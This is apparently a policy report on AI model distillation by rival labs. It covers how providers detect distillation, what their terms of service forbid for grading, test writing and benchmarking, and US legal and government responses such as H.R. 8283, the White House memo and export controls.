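Even when a detector is accurate, most of the accounts it flags may belong to honest customers, because honest customers far outnumber distillers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 5,000 belong to distillers. A classifier that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 4,500 distillers and 9,950 honest customers.

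Customers who lose access or have to show identification know about it and can complain, but those who get worse answers without being told may blame their own software or switch to a competitor. SecureWorld notes that now that the agencies have published the recommendation, any heavy user can reasonably wonder whether they are being given worse answers.

Looking for patterns across requests also requires keeping records. Anthropic is moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for none to be kept. It says this is mainly to guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the records could also help it detect distillation.

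Safety researchers and independent evaluators are especially likely to look like distillers, since they too may send thousands of similar requests from a new account. If the provider secretly reduces the depth of the model's reasoning, these researchers will be testing a weaker model than other customers get and may underestimate what it can do. The agencies recommend telling them about any changes, but the provider first has to know who they are, and it may not know that a graduate student using a personal account is one of them.

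## Contract terms, law and government measures

A rival that opens an account in its own name and spreads out its requests gives a provider little to detect. The provider then depends mainly on the terms the rival accepted when it signed up.

### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from accessing Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers also agree not to help anyone else do this. Training is only one example of the forbidden purpose, because under another clause "including" does not limit the words around it.

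The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) listed two exceptions. Customers could fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and they could train a model that mainly classifies or organizes data, as long as they did not distribute or sell it.

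Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the services to develop competing models or trying to extract or replicate the underlying models.

Read literally, Anthropic's rule covers much more than distillation. It would bar a rival chatbot company's engineers from using Claude Code to fix the company's billing page, because they would be using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI's and Google's rules on competition apply only to models, so the same work with GPT or Gemini would probably be allowed. The difference matters for MiniMax, which the US agencies criticized for writing internal software with Claude Code.

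Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is unclear about which models customers may train on Claude's outputs. It first prohibits customers from training or developing AI models without written permission, then allows models that don't compete with Claude, such as sentiment classifiers and summarization tools. It also forbids using outputs as "training targets", although that is the normal way to train a classifier on them. It clearly prohibits general-purpose chatbots. It doesn't mention grading, test writing or benchmarking.

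### The terms applied to five uses

For a lab that makes a general-purpose chatbot, these are plausible readings of the three rules, though a court or arbitrator could disagree:

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Training a reward model on verdicts | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, but the classifier exception might apply | Probably forbidden |
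| Live grading in RL | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Writing tests for RL | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Benchmarking to choose between versions | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| Benchmarking a finished model | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

OpenAI's 2023 wording might allow a lab to train a reward model on GPT verdicts. A reward model reads a response and returns a number, which is close to classifying data, and the lab would normally keep it in-house. But the lab's next step is to train a competing chatbot on the reward model's scores. It is unclear whether this still counts as using OpenAI's output to develop the chatbot, because the wording doesn't specify how indirect that use can be.

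With live grading, the frontier model's scores feed directly into the student's updates. The three rules don't depend on the student copying anything, so they can apply even if the student trained only on its own text.

Tests used in RL also help develop a model, but a lab may have obtained them for another purpose. Suppose a shopping company that also makes chatbots has a frontier model write tests for its warehouse software, and a year later turns the software and tests into training tasks. OpenAI's rule concerns what a customer does with output, so it would apply when the company made the tasks. Anthropic's rule concerns the purpose of access, so the company could argue that its purpose was innocent when the model wrote the tests.

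Whether benchmarking counts as model development depends on how the lab uses the result. Using scores to choose the best of eight versions is part of developing a model, but publishing a finished model's score is closer to advertising. Musk testified that using other companies' models to validate one's own is standard practice.

### Why a breach is hard to pursue

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. The Zephyr team downloaded GPT-4's scores from a public dataset, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from resellers. Anthropic's ban on helping third parties applies to the reseller but not to the buyer, and the reseller may have signed up under a false name.

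A customer who agreed to Anthropic's terms may owe little for breaking them, because the terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a lab's only spending was $82,000 on a million gradings, it would owe at most another $82,000. Anthropic can still suspend the account or ask a court to order the lab to stop, and a court might refuse to apply the cap to fraud.

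OpenAI's agreement is tougher because it lets OpenAI claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its restrictions and does not cap liability for willful misconduct. To win lost profits, though, OpenAI would have to show how much business it lost because the rival used its outputs, rather than because of the rival's own work. That requires an estimate of leverage, which researchers have measured only in small experiments.

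Both companies send most disputes to arbitration. Arbitrators usually work in private and do not set precedents, so even a successful claim might not clarify what "competing" means.

Copyright gives model developers little help against rivals who use their models' outputs. US law protects only works with a human author, which a model's answer may lack, and a grader's one-letter verdict would be too short to qualify anyway. Even if an answer qualified, OpenAI assigns any rights it has in the output to the customer. Anthropic does the same, but only for customers who comply with its terms, so it could claim to have kept any rights in outputs used for distillation.

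Providers also sell their outputs to anyone who meets their conditions, which makes it hard to call those outputs secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls their status as trade secrets a novel question. It suggests the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorized computer access, may fit better because the Chinese labs used false credentials to get around restrictions. That argument would be much weaker against a rival that paid under its own name. Prosecutors would also struggle to enforce any indictment against people in China. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a US think tank, also thinks these laws are probably not enough to deal with large, state-affiliated campaigns.

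The enforcement that providers have described is mostly account closures. Musk's admission that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models came in a lawsuit he brought against OpenAI over other matters.

### The White House memo

NSTM-4, the White House memo of April 23, 2026, commits the administration to share information about distillation campaigns with US developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices for defense, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memo imposes no penalties. On April 24, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

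Coordination between companies has been limited because they aren't sure what information antitrust law lets them share with competitors. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the memo also needs specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

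In the memo, Kratsios accuses foreign actors of campaigns to "distill" US models and "extract capabilities" from them. Neither phrase clearly includes or excludes buying grades or tests from those models.

### Whether H.R. 8283 covers grading and task writing

As introduced, the main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions for those purposes.

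Most of this wording covers much more than training on answers. A lab that has Claude grade its student model or write its tests is trying to train or improve another model. But the word "extracting" may not cover every use. A lab that trains a reward model on 100,000 verdicts has arguably extracted the judge's skill, while one that buys a test suite gets a product of that skill. The bill's introductory section adds to the doubt because it lists model weights and architectures as examples of capabilities, and API customers receive neither in any of the five uses.

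Officials could infer a customer's purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, their focus on particular skills, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Live grading could show all of these signs. A request for 80 scoring programs would probably show none, even if a rival used the programs to label millions of answers. An independent evaluator's traffic could also look suspicious, although the bill excludes model training that follows the provider's terms or has the provider's permission.

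The bill targets only foreign entities, so it would not apply to xAI. As introduced, it covers any foreign person, Chinese or not, who conducts such an attack on an American company's model. A European university that trained a public chatbot on GPT outputs in breach of OpenAI's terms could therefore fall under it.

The Center for Data Innovation supports legislation but considers this definition too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. Companies can change those terms, and Anthropic usually gives 30 days' notice when it does. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on similar criticism, describes a proposal to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. It also mentions calls for a public summary of the evidence against each accused entity and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. With a fraud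 requirement, the provider's wording on competition would matter less, but the law would not cover rivals who use honest accounts.

### Penalties and progress in Congress

H.R. 8283 would require the government to assess, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, which foreign entities had carried out such attacks. It would also create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to named foreign companies. The president could freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the US something to bargain with.

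The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 in April (*Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, from the bill tracker The Lobby, 2026). Just Security suggested that Congress might add the bill to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defense bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), so the defense bill was not yet law. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the government to pass H.R. 8283.

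A second, bipartisan bill from October would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defense, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

### Sanctions and chip rules

The Commerce Department can put a lab on the Entity List without a new law if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the lab's activities threaten US national security or foreign policy. As of mid-October, it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

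Adding a lab to the Entity List may not stop it from using US models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu (Z.AI) in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, and Anthropic later accused the company of using Claude through many accounts. A Just Security article proposes starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning the executives and resellers involved, and freezing the labs' own assets only if the distillation campaigns continue. The article acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

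A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 covers chips, not distillation. It requires licenses in order to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of US computing power in overseas data centers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

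The same article has rare evidence that providers' defenses are having an effect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. An anonymous source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. This is one person's account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from other causes. The safeguards and the chip rule could reinforce each other, because a lab that buys fewer frontier outputs may need more computing power for RL.

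### The case against restrictions

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the accusation against Moonshot in a statement that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the US had no evidence and no legal basis for its threats, and accused it of a double standard because many American companies distill Chinese models. It also cited large US multinationals as saying that distillation is widely used in the industry. CSET points out that the ministry rejects the claim that Chinese companies distilled US models while also arguing that the practice is common in both countries.

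The double-standard argument has limits because many Chinese models are open-weight, with licenses that often allow training on their outputs, while Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms. The ministry made a stronger point when it said the US had ignored how soon the Chinese models came out after the American frontier models. Lambert similarly argued that Fable 5 had come out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3.

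In a passage quoted on Willison's weblog in July, Thompson proposes the opposite of Congress's approach. He wants a law that declares collecting data for AI training to be fair use and bars terms that forbid distillation, at least for US companies. He argues that distillation is nearly impossible to stop because it consists of ordinary queries. His law would protect the labs from copyright claims over their training data and, in return, let other developers learn from their models.

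Under this proposal, an American lab could use Claude for all five purposes without breaking its contract. Anthropic would probably object, as it does in its help article, that competitors would profit from its investment and that models trained on Claude's outputs may lack its safeguards. The proposal as quoted doesn't stop providers from hiding their models' reasoning or setting prices, so it might change less than it appears to. If the account of Z.AI's delay is right, distillation may be easier to slow down than Thompson assumes.

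Lambert worries that broad rules would hurt open research. Ettinger and colleagues used several OpenAI models to help make Olmo 3's training data and published how they used each one. OpenAI's terms don't make clear whether a free model from a nonprofit competes with its products. H.R. 8283 would not apply to an American institute, but a foreign group that was equally open about its methods would give officials much of the evidence they needed to accuse it. A company that kept its training data secret would be harder to accuse.
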